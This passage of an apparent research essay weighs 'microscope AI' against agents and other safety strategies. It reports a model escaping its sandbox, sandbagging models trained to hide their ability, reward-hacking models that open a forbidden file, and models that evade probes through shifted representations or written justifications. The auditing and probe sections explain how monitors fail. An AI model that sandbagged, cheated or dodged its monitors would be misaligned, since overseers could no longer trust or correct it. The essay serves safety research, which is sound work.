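Although V shapes are familiar, the V-shape neuron was hard to understand because people had described it with nouns, and no noun covers both cats and cars. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* asks why a map of concepts formed by predicting text should resemble the one people form in childhood. Its example is an imagined neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated but are all produced in Italy.

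Cammarata describes a real neuron that is just as odd, which tracks the feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. Another fired mostly on "pr", but also on scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses revealed words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali helped explain the rest. In passages that thezvi quotes, Cammarata calls polysemanticity "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", which is close to Hubinger's reply to the curve.

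In all of these cases, though, the concept became familiar once somebody described it. Olah's prediction concerns concepts that stay obscure even after a good description, so these successes can't test it. Some of the 2–4% of poles in Qwen3-32B that nobody yet understands may represent such concepts, or better tools may be enough to explain them. Olah has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

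The best evidence about stronger-than-human systems is still the grandmaster study, in which top players got better at solving puzzles built from AlphaZero's concepts, but nobody could say exactly what they had learned. The result is mildly encouraging for a board game, where players can practise on as many positions as they like.

An alien concept could still be useful if people can turn it into something measurable, like the 11 numbers in the Alzheimer's classifier. If those numbers kept predicting the disease in new patients, a doctor could use them without understanding what they have in common. Measuring a concept isn't enough for a safety check, because inspectors can't tell whether a quantity belongs to a harmful plan if they can calculate it but don't understand it.

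### A description too large to grasp

A network can be too large to understand even if people can read every part of it. Olah compared interpretability to recovering source code from a compiled program. He accepted that the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. But he thought it would be faithful, and that people could understand it if they were willing to inspect every neuron.

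The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (known as Davidad) takes the opposite view, that people's understanding of a useful network is always incomplete. A good reason to think so is that if people fully understood how a network did something, they could write an ordinary program to do it, and they mostly use networks for tasks nobody knows how to program.

The labelling itself no longer looks impossible. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an anonymous post of 28 November, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. It switched off the weakest neurons until the prediction loss had risen by 2.9%, the same limit that Tigges and colleagues had reported. Its figures imply that Google's largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. At a minute each, one person could read a label for every neuron in about 11 working years, and a team could do it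 in one year.

Understanding how the neurons combine is a much larger job. The post reports that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons at once but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
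| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. To explain at this level of accuracy how the largest of these models predicts a single word, someone would have to account for 286,000 active neurons. Nanda's example of pointed objects and socks adds to the difficulty, since 1.3 million neurons form almost 900 billion pairs.

These counts measure how many neurons are active, not how readable they are, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the labels. The post also gives a reason for caution about mixture-of-experts models. In two of them, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, and a simple sorting program produced almost the same effect. inneratom-ai hasn't yet checked this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

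Cammarata thinks size can help because bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Each explained neuron also limits what its neighbours can plausibly be doing, much as solved words help with the rest of a crossword. He concludes that it may be easier to understand the whole network than to pick out a vague concept such as deception. Shone and Dunlap's work on single facts offers a little support. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts. A researcher who found some of them would therefore have clues to the others.

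Whether the remaining difficulty defeats microscope AI depends on what people want to use it for. Nobody understands all of the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but a programmer who wants to know how it reads a disk can find the right part. A biologist could likewise find what a model had learned about one family of enzymes, if somebody had organised and labelled the description. Davidad's point would not affect that use. It is a much stronger objection to relying on the microscope to check for learned optimisation, because that check has to cover the parts the biologist skips.

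### Conclusions that are not stored in the weights

Even a perfect reading of the weights would miss what a system works out only while it runs. For example, a language model can write out the steps to multiply 7,919 by 6,841 and get 54,173,879. Its weights contain a method for multiplying, but they needn't contain that answer.

This hardly matters for multiplication, because people can apply the method too, but it does matter for mathematical proof. Suppose a model proves a new theorem after writing a thousand pages of attempts, most of which fail. Before the run, its weights contained definitions, known results, and some information about which steps tend to work. A researcher could read all of these and still be far from finding the proof, just as someone who knows the rules of chess and a good deal of strategy may be far from finding the best move. Schut and colleagues faced this problem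 with AlphaZero, and used lines of play from its search program to find their concepts.

This objection gets stronger as systems become more general. A protein model is valuable mostly for the patterns it learned in training, which are already stored in its weights. A general reasoning system is valuable largely because it can combine what it knows in ways its training data never did, and there are far too many possible combinations to store.

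Developers could let the model reason at length on an isolated machine and record its activations at each step. The recording might contain the conclusion, but the text the model wrote normally would too, and reading that text means using the model as an oracle. Long reasoning is also a search through possible answers, which Hubinger's strict rule forbids. And developers usually get models to reason well by rewarding correct answers, so the trained model is no longer a pure predictor.

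The oracle has a further advantage in mathematics, because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust the system that produced it or look inside it. No such program exists for a new drug or an economic policy, so people would have more reason to examine what a conclusion about one rests on.

Inspection is still useful here, but its role is smaller. A model's weights encode estimates of which steps are promising, like the probabilities that Leela's network assigns to moves before any search. Mathematicians might learn something from these estimates about where to look for proofs. If a verified proof enlightens nobody, it might become clearer if researchers could see which concepts were active when the model produced the main idea. Both would add to human understanding, but someone would still have to do the reasoning.

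### Reading with the help of other AI systems

Hubinger's amplified overseer was hypothetical in 2019, but the agents that wrote descriptions for Tigges and colleagues are an early version of it. They are best at handling the scale of the job, because they can work through a million neurons, which people would find tedious. Much of their work is also easy to test by checking whether a description predicts when a neuron fires.

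Their practical value is less certain. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for detecting harmful text. These detectors generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoders had disappointed the DeepMind team. The neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

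AI readers can help with strange concepts too, as long as people can follow the explanation. A reader that knows Bengali and recognises encoded web addresses would have understood the "pr" neuron at once. If people can't understand a concept at all, the AI reader may still understand it, but its users will get only a simplified version. They can test that version's predictions but can't tell what it leaves out.

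Inspecting a model's weights mostly can't reveal conclusions that the model reaches only when it runs. An AI assistant could take facts from the weights and reason from them at length, but then the assistant would be doing the reasoning, and people would face the same choice between trusting its answer and looking inside it.

How much people need to trust the assistant depends on how they use its reports. If it describes a pattern in protein data, biologists can test the pattern in a laboratory, and an honest mistake only wastes their time. Safety checks require more trust, because checking reports at random quickly catches a careless assistant but is almost useless against one that lies about a few neurons. If an assistant describes 1.3 million neurons and gives false descriptions of ten that belong to a hidden plan, people who check a thousand at random have less than a 1% chance of including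 any of the ten.

Inspectors could have several assistants from different developers read the same network, or plant a few known faults and see whether the assistants report them, as in Olah's auditing game. They could also use an assistant too weak to deceive them, but it might also be too weak to understand the network. A strong assistant raises the original problem again, particularly if it is an agent that runs its own experiments, as the readers in Goodfire's study do. Inspectors would need grounds for trusting it that don't depend on its own reports. A developer that had such grounds for a very capable assistant could ask it many of its questions directly, and would have less need for microscope AI.

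## Whether inspection can compete with agents

Even if researchers could read everything useful in a network, developers would still have a reason to build agents, because an agent also carries out tasks. If inspection costs much more or achieves much less, a laboratory that relies on it will fall behind laboratories that build agents, and the most powerful systems will still be agents.

### Why tools tend to become agents

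Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tool AIs. Tool AIs answer questions and leave every action to people, as a map program does when it suggests a route.

Agents are more useful partly because people are slow. Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a person's review takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A person who accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions limits it to twice its present speed, however fast the program becomes. As AI improves, there is more to gain from removing the person, and doing so may be worthwhile even if the AI is worse in other respects.

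People may also stop adding anything to what a program can do alone. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by leaving most of the play to programs and choosing among the programs' suggestions. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes as trivial as a misclick increasingly decided games. People now mostly help by preparing openings.

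Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments. For example, a chemist might want to find a substance's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees, to within a tenth of a degree. If she plans all her tests in advance, she needs about 1,000, one for each tenth of a degree. If she chooses each test after seeing the last result, she can start at 50 degrees, then try 25 or 75, and keep halving the range, which takes only ten tests. A model trained on a fixed collection of data is worse off than the chemist who plans in advance, because nobody chose the data to fill the gaps in what the model knows.

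AlphaGo shows the same advantage in practice. DeepMind first trained it to predict moves from human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which exposed it to positions that the human games didn't contain.

Gwern also argues that agents can't do worse than tools, because an agent can always choose not to act. It can therefore match a tool where actions are useless and beat it where they help. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The argument also covers only performance, not accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face.

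### What this means for a microscope

Gwern's point about speed applies even more strongly to microscopes than to tools. People can act on a tool's answer immediately, but with a microscope they first have to find the relevant knowledge, interpret it and work out the answer themselves.

The point about learning applies only in part, because many of the choices on Gwern's list happen inside the computer. A network can give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input, as language models already do, or use more computation on hard cases. A separate program can tune the training settings or pick the most informative examples from a fixed collection. A predictor could benefit from all of this without acting in the world, although inspectors might also have to check the program that picks the examples.

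Microscope AI gives up learning that depends on acting, such as searching the web, running experiments or playing against itself. People can run experiments and add the results to the next model's training data, but only at human speed. Gwern's argument is therefore a stronger reason to think that a microscope must be slow to use than that it must lack knowledge.

### The cost of building a microscope

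Training competitiveness is whether developers can afford to build AI this way. Hubinger thought predictors would probably be competitive in this sense, given the success of GPT-2. Reinforcement learning can cost much more in complicated environments, because the system has to act to produce its own data and learns little from each attempt. Developers of chatbots and agents usually train a predictor first, so a microscope developer can stop after that stage and avoid the cost of further training. Hubinger warned that this saving doesn't matter if only reinforcement learning can produce a powerful system.

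A microscope has extra costs. Under the halting rule, a failed check wastes the training done so far. If good predictors almost never pass, a developer might have to pay for an unlimited number of attempts. Hubinger raises this problem for another proposal that relies on repeated checks, and it applies here too. A developer recovers the cost of training an agent from customers, whereas a microscope earns money only if someone pays for the findings.

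Hubinger left open how many resources it would take to extract what a predictor has learned. Go is a useful test because anyone can study a strong program without paying to train one. In a later review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan noted that players had free programs stronger than AlphaGo but that, as far as he knew, nobody had gained new knowledge of Go from their internals. He wasn't sure whether anyone had tried hard enough. The chess concepts and the possible sign of Alzheimer's disease have since shown that extraction can produce results, but each took a team of specialists. Extraction is therefore the more doubtful part of training competitiveness.

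### Few decisions or many

Hubinger called performance competitiveness, or whether the product can do the jobs people want done, "perhaps the biggest question mark" for microscope AI. Microscope AI can't supply fine motor control, since a person who has read how a network models a slipping cup still can't correct a robot's grip in time. It also can't help when there are too many small decisions to pay people to make them.

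Hubinger was more hopeful about a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive. Human time costs little compared with what is at stake in these decisions, and better knowledge might be enough to make people competitive with agents. Customers might pay extra for a human decision-maker, who may find it easier to negotiate with other people. He also suggested that people could use a microscope to learn how to safely build other systems for the jobs it can't do.

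Some invented figures show how much the number of decisions matters. If both methods start from the same trained predictor, its cost cancels out. For inspection, ten specialists, paid $300,000 each, spend a year extracting the relevant knowledge. A retailer has to settle a million refund requests. A person applying the extracted knowledge needs ten minutes for each, which costs $10 at $60 an hour, and an agent needs 10 cents' worth of computing. A drug company has to choose five drugs for trials that cost $100 million each. A panel of experts using the extracted knowledge costs $200,000 per choice, and an agent's analysis costs $1,000.

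| | A million refunds | Five drug trials |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the knowledge | $3 million | $3 million |
| People's time | $10 million | $1 million |
| **Total with inspection** | $13 million | $4 million |
| **Total with an agent** | $100,000 | $5,000 |

For the refunds, inspection costs 130 times as much as the agent. Even if extraction were free, inspection would cost 100 times as much, so better interpretability tools can't make it as cheap as the agent. The agent would remain cheaper unless its mistakes cost, on average, $12.90 more per request than people's mistakes.

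For the drug trials, the extra $4 million is less than 1% of the $500 million at stake. Inspection pays for itself if it makes each trial about 0.8 percentage points less likely to fail than the agent's analysis does. People would probably make the final choice either way, so the company is comparing two sources of advice.

Delay could matter far more than salaries. If the agent answers within days and each month of waiting costs the company $4 million, a year of extraction adds $48 million. Inspection would then have to make each trial about 10 percentage points less likely to fail, which is a large improvement to expect from a readout. Faster extraction would therefore help most where microscope AI already has a chance of competing with agents.

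### Agents in 2026

Developments since 2020 have mostly favoured agents. In late November 2026, thezvi reported that agentic commerce, in which AI agents shop on people's behalf, had grown 80-fold in three months. It started from a tiny base and was still too small to affect the economy, but microscope AI can't do this work.

thezvi also describes one programmer, Eli Tyre, who built software over two months with a Claude subscription and 70 hours of screen time. Tyre had Fable, a Claude model, estimate what the same software would have taken before, and its answer was at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. A model's estimate of how much time its own product line saves is weak evidence. But even if it is ten times too high, the software took a tenth of the time.

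Hubinger's other example of big-picture work that might suit a microscope was AI research, but the evidence now weighs against this. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers believed that much of the increase came from the help of AI. The estimate doesn't measure what share of the research AI carries out.

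Anthropic's own rules also suggest that the share is substantial. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. The promise would hardly be worth making if models contributed little to that research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI even used teams of agents to test its defences for containing agents. The teams tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws.

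AI research involves a few large decisions about what to try and many small jobs, such as writing code and running experiments. Agents can do the small jobs, but microscope AI is poorly suited to them. Researchers could still learn from inspecting a model when choosing a research direction, but a laboratory without agents would carry out the project much more slowly than rivals that use them.

### How long a leader could wait

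Olah mostly agreed with Gwern, but he thought the largest AI coalition might be able to stick with microscopes "for quite some time" if interpretability tools were very good and it had a strong lead over the next largest coalition. It could use that time to work out how to align agents, or to gain a decisive advantage in some other way.

Nobody has such a lead now. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading US companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and that they usually lead Chinese models by six to twelve months at most. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the Chinese gap is about six to seven months, and that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow American work so closely.

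That second estimate slightly strengthens the case for microscope AI. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They can, for instance, train on the outputs of American models or adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. The article argues that delaying the release of new models would probably preserve the true gap, because Chinese laboratories would have less to follow. A microscope developer never releases its model, so rivals would have no outputs to copy. But other American companies could still build their own agents within months, so a coalition would have to include them.

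Even a 14-month lead may be too short for Olah's purpose. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk from advanced AI very small will take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland concludes that the US would probably need an international agreement. If that's right, a coalition that used microscopes while it learned to align agents would probably need one too.

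### The pauses of 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 showed that AI companies will sometimes slow down. In July, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It says each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

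In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI paused training again later that month, after the incident in which an agent reached a public chatbot. It resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

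On 30 November, Amodei announced the latest pause, a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, will now start in January at the earliest, and later if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue and Anthropic is moving well over a hundred people to areas such as safety and monitoring.

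Outsiders can't check the delay because, as techtrenches.dev points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blog still argues that the company moved something. It says a similar delay appears in Anthropic's share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

These pauses support microscope AI less than they seem to. When OpenAI resumed, it went back to reinforcement learning, the training that microscope AI is meant to avoid. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the stage a microscope would need. Both companies slowed down to make their usual kind of system safer, and both have kept selling agents.

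No laboratory appears to have proposed inspection as the substitute for agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) lists developers' ability to look inside a model among the factors that determine whether people lose control of it, but this is an argument for auditing. The legislation he outlines would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace development at the frontier, but companies could still build agents. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, whereas Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China.

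Such rules could still create a niche for inspection. WPXI reports that Amodei wants to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A company that had trained a model but couldn't release it would already have paid for the training, and could study the model for little more than the cost of the researchers. If it had kept a copy from the end of pretraining, it would also have a pure predictor to study. Six weeks is very little time for such work, but a block lasting years would give researchers a real chance and would also hold back competing agents.

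### Whether better tools also speed up agents

Another objection is that interpretability research could make agents stronger. Researchers who understand why a network works may be able to build a better one, so a laboratory trying to make microscope AI competitive would also help rivals that build agents.

Olah accepts that this probably happens to some extent but expects the benefits to outweigh the harm. He thinks the main question is whether people who design models by understanding them can beat automated methods that try many designs and keep the best. If they can, capabilities will advance faster, but the field will also move towards deliberate design, which he expects to help considerably with alignment. If they can't, interpretability won't speed up capabilities much, and researchers can still use it for auditing.

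A commenter called Raemon said this reasoning fails if systems that nobody understands can never reach general intelligence, but partly understood ones can reach it without being reliable enough to align. Hubinger thought it unlikely that general intelligence required more understanding, because evolution had produced it by blind search and poorly understood methods were already powerful.

Byrnes argued that understanding what one trained model's weights and activations mean is good for safety, while understanding why a certain design or training method works mostly helps capabilities. Microscope AI needs only the first kind of understanding. Olah replied that this kind may also lead to better designs. Researchers learn little more from an ordinary experiment than whether a change made the model better or worse, but looking inside the model could show them what to change. For example, his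 team found that the neurons for three-dimensional curves in InceptionV1 all form in one place, so adding neurons there might improve how the model processes such shapes.

But Olah added that, while his team was working this out, someone else had simply added many layers, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. In Cammarata's later work on the same network, the improvements that made the last layer readable also came from ordinary engineering. Both examples suggest that understanding has tended to follow progress in capabilities. AI agents could change this if they make it easy to inspect a model after every experiment and redesign it accordingly.

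For microscope AI, the objection also applies to what the model has learned about the world. Inspecting a model trained on machine-learning papers and experiments could reveal better ways to train agents, and Hubinger himself listed AI research among the possible uses of microscope AI. Olah's reply doesn't cover this case, because the gain would come from the subject of the data and not from understanding how the network works. A developer could avoid this problem by training the model on proteins or medical records, but would then give up one of the few uses where a small number of human decisions might have a very large effect.

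## How the strategy compares with other safety strategies

Microscope AI gives up almost everything a model could do for people directly. Other safety strategies keep more of that usefulness and rely on different safeguards. A useful comparison covers what each strategy lets the model do, what people have to verify, what happens if they get it wrong, and which jobs the system can still do.

### Systems that answer questions

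People can get knowledge from oracles and tool AIs by asking, which is much quicker than inspecting a model and has so far worked better with language models. They then have to verify the answers, but there are some they can't check before acting on them, such as a forecast of next year's inflation.

Forecasts have a further problem when people read them. If an oracle predicts that a bank will fail, savers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Training that rewards accuracy would then reward the oracle for causing the failure. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive:

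1. The oracle writes its answer before anyone can see it.
2. A random draw decides whether to seal the answer, say in 1% of cases.
3. If the answer is sealed, nobody reads it until the outcome is known, and training then scores it against that outcome.
4. Otherwise people read and use the answer, and training ignores it.

The oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so it can't gain by influencing readers. But a developer who wants 1,000 scored answers has to ask roughly 100,000 questions. The forecasts also describe what would happen if nobody read them, which matters little for an earthquake forecast but a lot for a forecast about a bank.

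A microscope avoids this problem without a lottery, and so does an oracle that meets Byrnes's conditions of fixed training data and locked weights. The safety gap between a microscope and a carefully built oracle is therefore fairly small, and it almost disappears when the microscope's reader is a language model that answers questions about activations.

### Training on science alone

Hubinger describes STEM AI as closely related to microscope AI. In STEM AI, developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then use it to solve new ones. A model that has learned nothing about people should be much less able to trick them.

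Inspectors have to confirm that the model considers nothing outside its subject. Hubinger says this may not be enough, because a model that stays within its subject could still create another model that doesn't. He suggests also ruling out all learned optimisation, as in microscope AI, or ensuring that any search is myopic. Either condition might be easier to meet here, since a model that has to represent people may be more likely to become an agent itself.

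STEM AI gives people solutions, which makes it much more useful than microscope AI for designing a protein or a new material. Hubinger thinks the economic gains could easily exceed those from any other kind of advanced AI. But the system can't do alignment research, because that requires thinking about people and what they want from AI. The technology the system produced could make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggests using the system for science that might help indirectly, such as emulating a human brain in software, but is unsure whether this would work.

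Inspecting a model trained on human writing could inform alignment research, but this approach would lack STEM AI's protection against trickery. Developers can combine the two strategies by studying a protein model without deploying it, which provides both safeguards but means giving up the uses that each strategy rules out.

### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system is meant to explain observations and answer questions about them without having goals of its own. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to give answers with probabilities.

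The design is based on Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) · P(data | theory).

A theory gets more weight if it was plausible beforehand and if it makes the observed data likely. To estimate the chance of some event, the system averages over the theories:

P(event | data) = Σ P(event | theory) · P(theory | data).

Suppose a factory wants to release a new chemical into a river. One theory, with a weight of 90%, gives a 0.1% chance that the chemical will kill the fish. Another, with a weight of 10%, gives a 20% chance. The weighted average is about 2.1%, almost all of it from the less likely theory, whereas a system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 0.1%.

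This matters for one use that Bengio and colleagues suggest, a guardrail for agents. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and a fixed rule blocks the action if the estimate is too high. With a limit of 1%, the rule would block the chemical only if the system had taken the second theory into account.

Bengio also wants the system to treat text as a record of what somebody claimed, and to infer separately whether the claim is true. Scientist AI should be able to predict that a doctor in 1840 would blame cholera on bad air, and still give that explanation a low probability. If this worked, people could get the model's own estimate of what is true by asking, and would have less need to extract it from the activations.

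Such a system would be hard to build. Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the calculation, and that network could contain a learned search, as any neural network could. Christiano argued that the universal prior, an extreme version of the same averaging, could favour hostile planners. People would also have to verify the system's probabilities. They can compare forecasts with outcomes for common events, but catastrophes are too rare for this test.

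The 2025 paper is a research plan and doesn't report a finished system. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. Microscope AI has a practical advantage because it can start from predictors that developers already know how to train.

### Inspecting agents before release

Auditing, which Olah ranked first among the uses of interpretability, still lets developers deploy models as agents. But they have to find any dangerous flaw before release, because the deployed agent will have any flaw they miss.

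Researchers test auditing methods with larger versions of the auditing game that Olah's team played. A red team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and a blue team has to find it.

Anthropic ran a well-known auditing exercise in 2025. A red team trained a language model to pursue high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in training, even when those graders used silly criteria. The model had learned the criteria from invented documents. One was that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four blue teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and didn't find it.

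In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei writes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But the training data included documents about the graders' preferences, so the result doesn't show how much the teams would have found from the network alone. Amodei hopes that audits will become a kind of brain scan for AI, and says Anthropic's goal is to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

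A later game, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, was harder for the blue team, which had to find models that deliberately did badly on ability tests. The red team trained some models to perform poorly unless they received a password. It also made decoys and gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

Reading the models' transcripts didn't help, because the red team had trained them to imitate weaker models very closely. Prompts designed to make them confess also failed. Probes worked somewhat better at first, but the distracting habits then set off false alarms, and the blue team lost confidence in the probes. More training was the best way to recover the hidden abilities, and a single worked example from the relevant test restored full performance every time. But training also improved the honest models, so it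 couldn't reliably show which models had been holding back.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the paper behind the game, warns that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. It adds that some methods looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the blue team with an AI agent in *AuditBench* to get more data. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

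The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58%. With this tool, a second language model wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that inspect the model's internals helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

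These results seem to conflict with the sandbagging game, in which looking inside the models was more promising than studying their outputs. A likely reason is that many of the AuditBench models showed their flaws in ordinary answers, while the sandbagging models' answers revealed almost nothing. Inspection therefore seems most useful when behaviour looks normal, but in those cases nothing else can confirm the tools' findings.

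Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues when tested separately but didn't help the agent, which is another problem that also affects microscope AI. The agent sometimes used a tool too little, couldn't tell its useful results from noise, or failed to turn a clue into a guess. Accurate results are therefore of limited use unless whoever receives them can interpret them, though a stronger agent or a human expert might do better.

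All of these games use planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted flaws will also help find flaws that arise naturally. The AI Security Institute says its password-locked models may have been harder to catch than real deceivers, because real deceivers would have to reason about when to underperform.

Microscope AI needs the same tools to check for learned optimisation, but they have to be more thorough, because inspectors must rule out any search inside the model, not just find one flaw. A mistake does less harm, though, because a model that wrongly passes the check still can't act.

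### Segerie's case against interpretability

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disputed most of the reasons for relying on interpretability tools, working through a list that Nanda had collected. He argued that detecting deception with interpretability was out of reach, and that the field had been poor at predicting what future systems would do. He also thought interpretability could do harm by speeding up capabilities or giving people a false sense of control. He considered preventing deception more workable than detecting it, and thought too many new researchers were choosing interpretability over other safety work.

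The worry about false confidence applies mainly to the first step of microscope AI, checking the model for search. A laboratory that finds none may become less careful about who can run the model. The worry applies less to reading knowledge from the network, because people can test a claim about proteins without trusting the tool that suggested it. Segerie's point about priorities is harder to dismiss, because researchers could spend their time better elsewhere if asking a model or using ordinary statistics gives the same knowledge.

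The auditing games partly counter Segerie's argument, since blue teams have found hidden objectives that their models were trained to conceal. But these flaws were planted, and the models weren't trying to fool the tools, so the results don't refute Segerie's main claim about deception.

Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor any other current approach was likely to detect deception with high reliability. He still thought interpretability was worth having as one of several layers of defence. Microscope AI fits this view better than Hubinger's strict rule suggests, because its ban on letting the model act is a second layer.

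### Rewarding the way a model reaches an answer

Developers can also use interpretability to change a model during training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes an early version, in which rewards from probes trained a model to invent fewer facts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) extended the idea to cheating, flattery and several other problems.

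In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter model had to combine numbers to reach a target, but was given only a range that contained the target. The exact target was in a file that the model was instructed not to open. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could learn to solve every puzzle without opening the file.

The researchers used a probe to measure how strongly the model's activations indicated cheating during each attempt. They compared the attempt with others in the same group and reduced its reward:

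r′ = r − λs.

Here r is the ordinary reward, s is how many standard deviations the probe's score is above the group average, and λ is at most 0.4. A correct first answer normally earns 1. If the model cheated and the probe's score was 1.5 standard deviations above average, the reward could fall to 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4.

With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With the penalty, this behaviour almost disappeared, and the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. The effect carried over to chess puzzles the models hadn't trained on, where the ordinarily trained model opened a forbidden file 99% of the time and the penalised models did so at most 0.4% of the time.

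As with Olah's feedback on process, the danger is that the model may learn only to pass the probe's test. In a simplified example, a model represents cheating as the activations (3, 0) and honest work as (0, 0), so a probe that reads the first number can tell them apart. If training pushes that number down, the model may come to represent cheating as (0, 3). The old probe can no longer tell the two cases apart, but the model still distinguishes them, and a new probe could read the second number.

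Fel and colleagues saw this happen when they let training adjust the activations directly to lower the probe's score. The original probe's accuracy at recognising cheating fell from 98% to 57%, while a newly trained probe reached 97–98%. When the score affected only the reward, the original probe stayed 87–90% accurate. In a similar experiment on harmful answers, direct adjustment eventually made the original probe rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

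A concept can also become undetectable to every linear probe. Suppose a model represents its presence as either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and its absence as either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The two points for presence average (0, 0), and so do the two for absence, so no weighted sum of the coordinates can separate presence from absence. The product of the coordinates can, since it is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. Fel and colleagues found something like this in an image classifier after they repeatedly removed the information about a photograph's background that a linear probe could detect. At the layer where they removed it, a new linear probe did little better than guessing, but a nonlinear probe still identified the background almost perfectly.

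Even when training can't adjust the activations directly, the model can learn to write text that doesn't trigger the probe. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that some models did this by including a justification for their cheating. Others remained honest when the penalty was strong enough and training also kept them close to their original behaviour. In Goodfire's experiments on harmful answers, very long training produced moralising passages and repeated refusals, which scored well but were useless.

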